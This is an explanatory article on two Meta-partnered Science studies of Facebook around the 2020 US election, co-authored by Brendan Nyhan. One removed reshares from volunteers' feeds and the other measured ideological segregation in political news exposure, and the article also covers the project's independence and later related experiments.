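# Two Facebook studies co-authored by Brendan Nyhan: removing reshares, and ideological segregation in political news

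## The 2020 election project and Nyhan's part in it

In July 2023 the journal *Science* published two studies of Facebook during the 2020 US presidential election. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist and professor at Dartmouth College who mostly studies misinformation and political misperceptions, co-authored both. *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News but Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions* describes an experiment in which the researchers removed reshares (posts passed on from someone else) from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, but their political opinions did not measurably change. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook* measures how much the political news seen by liberals differed from that seen by conservatives. The researchers found a high degree of separation, strongest on the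 right.

Both papers came out of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a joint project of outside academics and researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms and was called Facebook until 2021. The background to the project is an old dispute about whether social media drives people apart politically or mostly reflects divisions they already have.

### How a Facebook feed worked in 2020

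In 2020, Facebook showed each user a different feed, a scrolling column of posts. Apart from advertising, the posts came from the user's friends, from Pages (public profiles of organisations and public figures, such as a newspaper or a senator) and from Groups (shared spaces where members post to one another). In an interview for Reimagining the Internet's *Facebook scores your politics with a number*, Nyhan stressed that feeds of this kind contained only content from accounts users had chosen to follow. Platforms have since mixed in more and more posts from accounts a user does not follow, and TikTok barely has a following structure.

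Reshares loosened that rule, because when a friend reshares an article from a newspaper's Page, it can appear in the feeds of people who never followed the newspaper. In the project's press release, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (University of Texas at Austin), Andrew Guess of Princeton, who co-led the reshares study, said that most of the political news people see in their feeds comes from reshares.

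Feed ranking is the software that determines which available posts a user sees, and in what order. It moves up posts that the user is likely to engage with and applies the company's other priorities. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, a *Nature* paper from the same project, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that the average participant with a normal feed had 267 content views on a typical day. Politics made up only about 7 percent of what the median US user saw.

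Algorithmic amplification is the extra reach that content gets from feed ranking. The term means little unless the alternative is stated, such as a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Social amplification is the extra reach that content gets because users pass it on or engage with it. A woman who reshares a story about postal ballots with her 300 friends amplifies it socially, and the ranking software amplifies it algorithmically if it then places the story above newer posts in their feeds. But the software may have placed it there because other people had already commented on it, and the higher position will bring more comments. Facebook also recommends accounts to follow, so its software influences even which sources users choose. Nyhan said in the interview for Reimagining the Internet that human behaviour and algorithms are hard to separate cleanly at any of these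 steps.

### Who set the terms

Talia Jomini Stroud, a communication scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Reimagining the Internet's *Does Facebook change your politics* that the project grew out of regret, inside and outside Facebook, at not having data on social media's role in the 2016 election. Gary King and Nate Persily had founded Social Science One, an initiative that brokers partnerships between companies and academics. They recommended that Stroud and Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, lead the new effort. Both already chaired committees at Social Science One. Stroud and Tucker recruited 15 more academics from the same circle, and nearly everyone they approached said yes, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

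Facebook (2020) announced the project that August, listed the 17 academics by name, and expected papers in mid-2021 at the earliest. The first four appeared on 27 July 2023, three in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The project is still producing papers. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) appeared in July 2026.

The academics proposed and selected the research questions and study designs. According to the University of Texas at Austin, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. The research also had to concern the 2020 election.

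Nyhan and colleagues state in their paper that the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and the text, and that Meta could not block a result. The company could review papers before publication and remove confidential or personally identifying information. The researchers also preregistered their studies, meaning they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before they had the data. Preregistration makes it much harder for Meta or the academics to quietly drop an unwelcome finding.

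Meta paid for the research, but the outside academics took no money from the company for their work on it. Academics who work with a platform often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Justin Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023) that these academics refused any such arrangement because they expected intense scrutiny, and so never had the raw data on their own computers. The no-pay rule did not cover earlier work, and Nyhan's curriculum vitae lists a $100,000 research award from Facebook in 2019, shared with three colleagues, for a study of WhatsApp fact-checking in India.

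Only company employees could work with private individual-level records. When the project began, King and Persily wrote that the outside researchers would see data only after privacy protection, for instance with identities removed or users combined into totals. Analyses of individuals also required their consent. The academics received data on the whole platform only as aggregates. According to a note in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project, Meta wrote the code that turned raw platform records into usable data, and the outside researchers reviewed and approved it. They could also ask a Meta colleague to share a screen and run something while they watched. This is much better than taking a company's word for its numbers, but it falls short of the access social scientists normally have. Since publication, other researchers have been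 able to apply for controlled access to de-identified data through an archive at the University of Michigan.

### Wagner's assessment

Facebook invited Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the whole process and comment on it in public. He sat through about 350 online meetings and two days of in-person sessions, for a total of more than 500 hours of observation. He also conducted 41 interviews and read drafts, emails and the journals' reviews.

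He published his conclusions in *Science* alongside the first papers, under the title "Independence by Permission". He judged the research rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical and path-breaking, but concluded that the project should not be a model for future collaborations between industry and academia. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, quotes his criticism that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers."

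He explained what he meant most clearly in the interview with Hendrix. Some of the academics had wanted to invent new features and test whether they made polarization better or worse, but Meta refused. The academics could only turn off or reduce existing parts of Facebook. The reshares experiment fits within that limit because it removes something the platform already had.

Meta also influenced the order of the work. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments on the platform to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. This could be read as an attempt to get favourable headlines early, but Wagner pointed out a more innocent explanation, which is that experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like causal results. He did not claim to know which explanation was right, and the outside academics agreed to the order. As a result,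 three of the first four papers the public saw contained an experiment with little or no effect on political attitudes.

The leaders of one of the *Science* papers wanted network data, which record who is connected to whom, but Meta would not provide them at the individual level. After the journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team in the project was using a different kind of network data, which the paper's leaders had not known to ask for. Former employees had told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. He could not tell whether that had happened here or whether there had been a misunderstanding. But he saw Meta's researchers freely offer suggestions about method, and the academics made the final choice.

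Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the outside researchers had enjoyed "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". That is hard to reconcile with what Wagner observed over three years. Wagner considers the numbers in the two *Science* papers trustworthy, and his objections give little reason to doubt them. But the objections are a reason to ask which other studies the academics might have run if they had had more freedom.

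### Nyhan's role

Nyhan was one of the 15 academics whom Stroud and Tucker selected. He is a co-author of all four papers from July 2023 and a lead author of one, the *Nature* paper on like-minded sources, which he led with Jaime Settle, Emily Thorson and Magdalena Wojcieszak. (Like-minded sources are friends, Pages and Groups that a Meta classifier predicts to share a user's political leaning. Cross-cutting sources are those with the opposite leaning.)

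Nyhan led neither of the two *Science* papers. Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the reshares paper, which has 29 authors, and Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer led the segregation paper, which has 27. Meta also had its own lead researchers. Pablo Barberá held that role on all four papers, and Meiqing Zhang joined him on the segregation study. The project's rules gave the lead academic authors final control over analysis and wording, so Nyhan shares credit and responsibility for both *Science* papers but did not have the final say on either.

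### An experiment and a description

The two papers differ in what they can establish. For the reshares study, the researchers randomly assigned consenting users either to keep their usual feeds or to see feeds without reshares from friends, Pages or Groups. Random assignment makes two large groups alike on average in everything else, including age, party and interest in politics, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, removing reshares caused the difference. Stroud told Reimagining the Internet that the ability to run this kind of experiment was the main reason for working with Meta, since outsiders can't change people's feeds without the company.

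The experiment's results are clear, but they come from a narrow setting. Everyone in it had agreed to take part, and they were heavy users. The group with unchanged feeds spent 73 percent more time on Facebook each day than the average US monthly user, a figure Iyer takes from the paper. The experiment lasted three months, around one election. It changed only individual participants' feeds while the rest of Facebook went on resharing as before, so it cannot show what would happen if the company abolished reshares for everybody.

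González-Bailón, Lazer and their co-authors did the segregation study without changing anyone's feed. They used aggregate data on 208 million American adults, the active users whose political leaning Meta could estimate, and compared three audiences for each political news link. The potential audience is everyone who could have seen the link, the exposed audience is everyone who saw it in their feed, and the engaged audience is everyone who clicked, reacted, commented or reshared. The data cover so many users that there is little worry about an unusual sample of volunteers, at least for conclusions about Facebook itself.

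If liberals and conservatives overlap less in the exposed audience than in the potential one, something between the two steps has separated them. Feed ranking is the obvious possible cause, but people also differ in how often they open Facebook and how far they scroll. The potential audience itself depends on earlier choices about whom to befriend and which Groups to join, some of which people made on Facebook's recommendation. Stroud, when asked whether the study could separate the algorithm from personal choice, said that the two are "tough to pull apart" and that the paper does not do so conclusively.

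## What happened to feeds when reshares were removed

In August and September 2020, Facebook placed a survey invitation at the top of US users' feeds. Iyer reports that the company showed it to 14.6 million people and that 193,880 of them, or 1.3 percent, agreed to take part. They consented to answer five surveys and share their Facebook activity with the researchers. About 23,000 of these volunteers were in the reshares experiment, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an article from Princeton SPIA, the public affairs school where Guess teaches.

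The researchers removed all reshares from the feeds of randomly chosen participants and left original posts in place. The other participants, the control group, kept their normal feeds. The change lasted from 24 September to 23 December 2020, covering the last weeks of the campaign, election day on 3 November and much of the dispute over the result.

Nyhan and colleagues give the survey schedule in their paper on like-minded sources, which describes a parallel experiment on the same dates. Participants answered two surveys before the change and three during it, in October, November and December. The two experiments probably shared a control group, because their published control figures for like-minded and cross-cutting content are identical. Facebook's records showed what appeared in each feed and what the user did with it, so the researchers needed the surveys only to learn what people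 knew and thought, and what they did off Facebook.

### What replaced the reshares

Reshares made up about a quarter of the posts in Facebook feeds, according to *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*, a review of the paper by the think tank R Street. When the experiment removed them, other posts took their place. Iyer reports that the share of the feed from friends fell by 10 percentage points, while the share from Groups rose by 8 and the share from Pages by 2. Friends evidently contribute a lot of their content by resharing other people's posts. The experiment therefore compares a feed with reshares to a feed with more Group posts, and its result includes any effect of those extra posts.

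Removing reshares cut political news in participants' feeds by more than half, according to the University of Texas at Austin. Guess told Grossmann (2023), in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that political news normally made up about 6 percent of those feeds. The university also reports that political content of all kinds fell by nearly 20 percent and that content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6 percent. Untrustworthy sources are accounts, Pages and Groups that Meta had flagged for repeatedly posting content that fact-checkers rated false. The table applies these cuts to each category's normal share of the feed and adds Iyer's figures on political leaning.

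| Average share of the feed | Normal feed | Without reshares |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | about 11% |
| Political news | about 6% | under 3% |
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 1.8% |
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Politically moderate sources | 22.6% | 26.2% |

Iyer also writes in the primer that untrustworthy news fell "from 6.2% to 2.5%". This is almost certainly a mistake, because the researchers found that untrustworthy sources made up only 2.6 percent of the normal feed. The starting point and the size of the drop both fit political news.

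The changes are modest in daily terms. The average participant had 267 content views a day, about seven of them from untrustworthy sources. Removing reshares would cut those seven to about five, if the total stayed the same. It would also cut daily views of political news by at least eight.

Participants saw far less political news once reshares were removed. Its share of the feed fell by more percentage points than the share of all political content. If the researchers counted political news as political content, then other political posts, such as a Group member's opinion about the election, took up at least as much of the feed as before.

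With or without reshares in their feeds, participants saw about 2.6 times as much content from like-minded sources as from cross-cutting ones. Removing reshares reduced both kinds by about 5 percent, and content from moderate sources took their place. So reshares made feeds more partisan overall, without tilting them further towards the user's own side.

### Fewer clicks

People without reshares also spent about 5 percent less time on Facebook than the control group. They spent 64 percent more time on it than the average US monthly user, compared with 73 percent more in the control group. Iyer found no sign in the paper that participants moved to other platforms instead. Participants without reshares clicked and reacted less often, and in particular followed fewer links to news sites with strongly partisan audiences.

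Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, think this result confirms what Facebook already knew. (Ravi Iyer worked at the company for more than four years, and is not the Iyer who wrote the primer.) They say Facebook's internal studies found that bullying reports and views of misinformation fell after the company removed some of the incentives for engagement from its ranking software. Facebook later stopped optimising political content for comments and reshares. They conclude that optimising for reshares substantially increases how much divisive content people see.

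The experiment supports this only indirectly. It removed reshared posts, but Facebook's software could still rank an original post higher if it predicted that many people would reshare it. The researchers did not test a feed whose ranking did not use reshares as a factor.

### Why people knew less about the news

Removing reshares did not measurably change participants' political opinions, but it reduced their knowledge of the news. When surveys asked them to identify events from the past week's news, those without reshares did worse.

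Reshares carry most of the political news in people's feeds, and Guess told Grossmann that reliable sources are more common than unreliable ones among them. Removing all reshares therefore takes away some misleading stories and a larger number of accurate ones.

The published figures fit his account. Political news fell by about three percentage points or more as a share of the feed, while content from untrustworthy sources fell by only 0.8. Even if every lost post from an untrustworthy source was political news, roughly three quarters of the lost political news came from sources that Meta had not flagged. Some of those sources may still have been poor, since a source can be misleading without having a record of false ratings.

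A separate experiment found a similar effect. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, the researchers had some users deactivate their accounts and then showed them 12 headlines, half of them true. Those who had deactivated knew slightly less about current political events, by 0.07 standard deviations, but just as much about sports and entertainment. Users seem to learn a little about politics from Facebook that they don't pick up elsewhere.

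The abstract of *Reshares on social media amplify political news* reports clear decreases in knowledge "within the sample" when reshares were removed, but it is less certain that knowledge would fall among all Facebook users. The sample average effect compares participants without weighting them. For the population average effect, the researchers weighted participants to resemble all US users on characteristics such as predicted ideology, number of friends, political Pages followed and days active. Answers from someone who rarely opens Facebook and follows no politicians count for more, because that person represents many similar users who didn't volunteer. The weighted estimate is more relevant to ordinary users but noisier, because it depends more heavily on fewer people.

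The true effect may also be smaller outside the sample. According to *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* (Facebook, 2020), political content made up about 6 percent of what Americans saw on the platform, less than half the 13.5 percent in participants' feeds. Removing reshares can take little political news away from users who see hardly any on Facebook. Weighting also cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as whatever led 1.3 percent of people to accept the invitation.

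### How posts spread across the platform

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), which Nyhan also co-authored, traced where posts went, while the experiment measured what reshares brought into individual feeds. It covered about 1.02 billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between 1 July 2020 and 1 February 2021. Only 12.1 million of them, or 1.2 percent, were reshared at least 100 times, but those accounted for 54.5 percent of all views. For privacy reasons, the academics received data on individual posts only for those with at least 100 reshares.

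The researchers drew each post's spread as a tree, with the original at the root and every reshare as a branch. A tree is broad if many people reshare at the same step and deep if the post passes along a chain from friend to friend. They measured the shape by its structural virality, which is the average number of steps between any two points in the tree. If nine people reshare a post directly from its source and nobody else reshares it, the score is 1.8. One of the paper's examples, with 99 reshares in chains up to 12 steps long, scores 7.7.

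On Facebook in 2020, a post usually reached a large audience because a large account had published it, and long reshare chains were rare. Most large reshare trees had fewer than five steps, and more than half started from Pages. A Page can have unlimited followers, and the average was about 18,000. Facebook limits users to 5,000 friends, and the average US user had 495. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, 24.4 percent of those from Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 8.2 percent of those from users.

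Fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of the large posts false, and users had started 89 percent of them. One, a phone video of a woman complaining that poll workers were handing out Sharpies to invalidate ballots, was reshared 115,000 times. False posts spread more slowly and through longer, narrower chains than other posts with the same number of reshares. They also got fewer views on average. Fewer than 1 percent of users produced most of the reshares of misinformation, and these users tended to be older and more conservative.

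The researchers suspect that Facebook's own rules caused much of this pattern. Facebook reduced the visibility of later posts from any Page with two false ratings in 90 days, or any Group with three. Users did not face the same penalty until 2021, after the study period, so misinformation could keep spreading between friends even after Facebook had restricted Pages and Groups. The explanation is plausible, but the penalty on Pages and Groups was in force throughout the study, so the researchers could not compare the results with a period without it.

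Removing reshares may have cut false content by more than the experiment's 30.6 percent, given how heavily misinformation seems to depend on reshares. That figure covers posts from untrustworthy sources, whatever the posts said, and leaves out false posts from anyone Meta had not flagged. González-Bailón and colleagues found that only about 16,000 of the 114,000 false posts also carried their own "untrustworthy" label. Their label covered Pages, Groups and websites but not users, so it is not quite the same as the experiment's, but the gap is large enough to make a bigger cut plausible.

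The same data show that autumn 2020 was unusual. Between 1 July and 1 December, the number of large trees fell by about 30 percent overall, about 70 percent for political posts and about 90 percent for misinformation. Views of large misinformation posts dropped from around 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election, then jumped the day after. Interest in politics can't have collapsed in the last weeks of a close presidential race. The researchers' simplest explanation is that Facebook was moderating content more and more aggressively.

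### The emergency changes to ranking

Facebook had prepared temporary "break the glass" measures to reduce harm around the election. One was a "virality circuit breaker" to slow the spread of misinformation. According to a press report quoted in Media Matters' *Facebook reportedly tweaked its algorithm*, another gave more weight to Facebook's secret quality scores for news publishers, which normally played a minor role in ranking the feed. Mark Zuckerberg agreed to this change several days after the election so that authoritative news would appear more prominently.

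Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected to the companion study of chronological feeds because of these measures. That study, which Guess, Malhotra and Pan also led, found more untrustworthy content in a newest-first feed than in Facebook's normal one. But Meta made 63 emergency changes to the normal feed during the experiment, and the paper did not report them. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, when the comparison was partly with a temporary, stricter version.

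To estimate how much the ranking changes mattered, the critics used a separate Meta dataset of views of news links. Untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by about 24 percent between election day and early March 2021, when Facebook reversed the changes. The critics rated outlets with Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores reliability, and got similar results with another rating service. This before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the ranking changes from the effect of changes in what outlets published after the election. The critics acknowledge that their period only partly overlaps with the experiment's.

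The measures may have started earlier than they assumed. González-Bailón and colleagues date the first intense period from 9 October to 10 December, which covers 63 of the experiment's 91 days. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) draws on their timeline to list changes to the feed algorithm on 29 September and on four days in October. If these dates are right, Facebook was adjusting the normal feed for most of the experiment.

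The original authors replied that their results had always been relative to the ranking Facebook used at the time and that readers should not extend them to other periods. They stood by the paper's overall conclusions and noted that it had warned that a different ranking system might give different results, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, decided that no correction was warranted but published an editorial so that readers would know of the concerns, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

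The reply is correct about what the experiment measured, but readers can't learn from a general warning about other ranking systems that this one was changing during the study. Wagner, the project's observer, told Thorp that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming, but the academics on the 2024 diffusion paper asked the company for more details of the measures and did not get them. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later preprint, extends the complaint to the project's original publications, on the grounds that none of them explicitly mentioned the measures.

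The problem is milder for the reshares experiment. In the chronological study, only one group had Facebook's ranking, so a change to ranking altered one side of the comparison. In the reshares study, both groups had Facebook's ranking, and most emergency changes would have reached both. The difference between them is still a sound estimate of what removing reshares did that autumn.

The size of the effects may still be specific to those months. If the circuit breaker was already limiting viral misinformation, the normal feed had fewer bad reshares to remove, so removing reshares in an ordinary month could cut untrustworthy content by more than 30.6 percent. The extra weight for authoritative publishers probably also made the remaining reshares more informative than usual, so the experiment may overstate how much news knowledge people would lose without reshares at other times.

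## Why political opinions did not measurably change

In the reshares surveys, the researchers measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. They also measured issue polarization, the distance between partisans' positions on policy questions, and asked about belief in factual claims, trust, the legitimacy of the election and support for political violence. The researchers could not distinguish the effect of removing reshares from zero on any of these measures.

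Andrew Guess told Princeton SPIA that the ranking of posts and the features that let them go viral substantially shape what people see on Facebook and Instagram. But he and his colleagues found "limited evidence" that this affected people's political attitudes or their behaviour off the platform.

### What the result rules out

The average answers of two large groups will always differ a little by chance. Researchers report an effect only when the difference is bigger than chance would plausibly produce, so they can miss a small real effect. A null result from a big experiment is therefore good evidence against large effects but weak evidence against small ones.

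In the parallel experiment on like-minded sources, which had about as many participants, Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight of their main attitude measures. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, for vote choice and views of the candidates, was 0.056. If that small difference was real, people who saw less from their own side became slightly more consistent in their ideology.

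Surveys often measure affective polarization by asking people to rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees on a "feeling thermometer". If the gap between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 40 degrees, a figure assumed here for illustration, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would be about 5 degrees. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap in the United States has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. With the assumed standard deviation, the researchers can rule out effects as large as eight years of that growth, but they could have missed an effect equal to two or three years of it.

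Those limits apply to the estimated average effect in the population, which is noisier than the estimate for the sample. Within the sample, the smallest detectable effect on affective polarization was 0.019 standard deviations, or less than one degree on the same assumption. The project's conclusions are therefore firmer for its volunteers than for ordinary users.

The researchers also checked whether some kinds of people reacted more than others. They made 272 estimates for subgroups defined by traits such as ideology, digital literacy and how much political content people had seen before. None was statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests.

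### Why opinions may be hard to move

Politics takes up little of most people's Facebook feeds, and they also hear about it elsewhere. Someone who lost eight political news posts a day could still get the same stories from television or a colleague.

Persuasion is also difficult, even for professionals. In both parts of his interview for Reimagining the Internet, Nyhan compared Facebook posts with political advertising. Campaigns design every second of an advert to change minds, and the effects are still extremely small. He and his host discussed a 2017 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 49 field experiments on campaign contact, which found an average persuasive effect of zero. In another experiment, Broockman and Kalla paid heavy Fox News viewers to stop watching for a month. The viewers changed how much they trusted Fox but did not rethink their politics.

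Three months is also a short time for people who have used Facebook for years, and Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design can't capture the effects of earlier use. They found no sign that the results varied with how long ago someone had joined, which is weak evidence against the idea that years on the platform had already fixed people's views. They add that people's minds may be especially hard to change during a bitter presidential campaign.

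The reshares experiment removed accurate reporting along with misleading and partisan posts. If some of the removed posts had been inflaming people and others calming them, the two effects could have cancelled out.

### Stronger changes, similar results

Attitudes also did not measurably change in the like-minded experiment, which altered the feed more than the reshares experiment did. This suggests that the reshares result was not simply due to too small a change. The researchers cut content from politically similar sources from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of the feed, or from about 143 views a day to 92. Cross-cutting content rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, and participants saw slightly less uncivil language. They also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts that remained, which offset a small part of the change.

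In the project's most drastic experiment, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid some users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day. A control group got $25 to stay away for one week. Deactivation reduced political participation, mainly online. It may also have reduced support for Donald Trump, but that estimate did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The effects on affective and issue polarization, the perceived legitimacy of the election and voter turnout were all close to zero.

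Deactivation removes reshares along with everything else on Facebook, so this result makes it harder to attribute the reshares finding to a weak intervention. However, an earlier deactivation experiment, in 2018, did reduce political polarization, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

The project's researchers also removed political adverts from some users' feeds, and Stray and colleagues list that experiment among those that found no effect on political attitudes. Most recently, in July 2026, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues reported that an experiment cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent had no measurable effects on beliefs or attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content.

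The 70 percent cut removed few posts for most people because they saw little untrustworthy content to begin with. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney calculated that the cut removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day. He also objected that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice. Misleading material about COVID vaccines that nobody flagged had an estimated 46 times the total impact of the material fact-checkers flagged. The experiment is a fair test of removing known repeat offenders, but much of the misleading content on Facebook probably came from other sources.

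A study from outside the project found a similar result for factual beliefs. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined records of people's online activity with two large surveys that followed Americans over time, one during the 2020 election and one during the pandemic. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Garrett did not assign social media use at random, so the study is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment. But it doesn't depend on Meta's cooperation, or on taking something away from users for a few weeks.

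### Slow effects and shared effects

These experiments would probably all miss an influence that builds up slowly. If Facebook had caused the entire 0.6-degree annual rise in affective polarization, its effect over three months would be 0.15 degrees. On the assumption used above, that is well below what the like-minded experiment could detect, even among its own participants. Over 15 years, the same influence would add up to 9 degrees.

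The real figure must be lower, because polarization was rising before Facebook existed. But the example shows that a short experiment can reveal little about gradual change. That is a reason to be unsure about long-term effects, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

The researchers also changed only individual feeds, not the society around them. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the US, and almost all of them kept their reshares. A woman in the experiment might not see a reshared story about ballot fraud, but her brother could still tell her about it at dinner. Such contact makes the two groups more alike and hides part of any effect. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, makes the related point that changing feed algorithms alters how people interact as well as what they read.

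The people who write the posts also respond to what spreads. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages and people learn from this what spreads, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. If a senator's staff have learned that angry posts get reshared, they won't start writing calmer ones just because a few thousand volunteers can no longer see reshares. Both groups in the experiment would still see the angry posts, so comparing the groups would not reveal this effect.

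Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own study. If many people left Facebook at once, news outlets might change what they cover. To measure effects like these, researchers would need to change the platform for whole communities and compare them with others.

### Experiments on X that did find effects

Since 2024, researchers working without the platforms' cooperation have found some effects on attitudes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder participants' feeds on X, formerly Twitter. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers classed a post as polarizing if it had at least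 four. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

For one group, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for a week. Those participants then felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of the posts became 2.48 degrees cooler. The researchers compare these shifts to about three years of change in national polarization. The estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so it is unclear how long the change lasted.

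In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards more conservative views on policy and current events. They were more likely, for instance, to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

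The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, some users began to follow those accounts, and people usually keep following an account after the algorithm is turned off. This explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

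If the explanation is right, introducing reshares could have had a larger effect than removing them from established users did in the reshares study. Participants had used Facebook with reshares before the experiment, and some had presumably discovered Pages and Groups through them. They would have kept following those accounts after the reshares disappeared.

Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these tests, over six months around the 2024 election. The co-authors included Guess, Joshua Tucker and Magdalena Wojcieszak, who had all worked on the Meta project. A browser extension re-ranked feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit in one of five ways. One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible outlets. Together the rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, including a drop of about 1.5 degrees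 in the gap between feelings towards the two parties. They did not affect news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

| Change to the feed | Participants | Length | Result for polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshares removed | about 23,000 | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Fewer like-minded sources (Nyhan and colleagues) | 23,377 | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Facebook account deactivated (Allcott and colleagues) | 19,857 | 6 weeks | Close to zero |
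| Fewer untrustworthy sources (Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues) | nearly 16,000 | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Polarizing posts moved down or up on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1,256 | 1 week | 2.11 degrees warmer or 2.48 degrees cooler towards the other party |
| X's algorithm switched on or off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None, but switching on moved policy views by 0.12 standard deviations |
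| Five alternative rankings on three platforms (Stray and colleagues) | 9,386 | 6 months | Gap between the parties about 1.5 degrees smaller |

These results conflict less with the Meta studies than they first appear to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations for Facebook users in general, but 0.027 is much smaller. They might have detected an effect of 0.027 among their participants, but the experiments also changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility, whereas the reshares study removed family photos and fair reporting along with insults.

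X is also much more political than Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds contained very little politics, and about 32 percent of the posts their participants saw concerned politics or social issues. In the reshares study, normal Facebook feeds contained 13.5 percent political content. A change that works on X may have less effect on Facebook because there is less political content for it to act on.

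### How Nyhan, Meta and *Science* read the results

In the second part of his interview for Reimagining the Internet, Nyhan said that people make "a kind of inferential mistake" about social media. They see polarization more directly there than anywhere else, mostly among an unrepresentative minority who are very engaged in politics, and conclude that social media polarized them. He thinks the causes are much older.

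American politics was fiercely partisan in the late 19th century. Nyhan regards the calmer decades after the Second World War as an exception that depended on both parties keeping race off the national agenda. This left each party internally divided, which reduced the conflict between them. After the civil rights revolution, the parties sorted into two opposed camps, a process that began long before Facebook.

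The null results fit this account but can't establish it, for the reasons given above. The history is better evidence because it shows that social media did not start the rise in polarization, though social media may have added to it.

Nyhan still thinks social media can be harmful, but he wants researchers to worry less about persuasion in general and more about acute harms, such as attempts to overturn an election, vaccine hesitancy in a pandemic and violence by extremists. He also wants them to study the few people who consume large amounts of harmful content. He cited a former head of Facebook's civic team, who had argued that the company should manage for the 99th percentile of exposure to such content.

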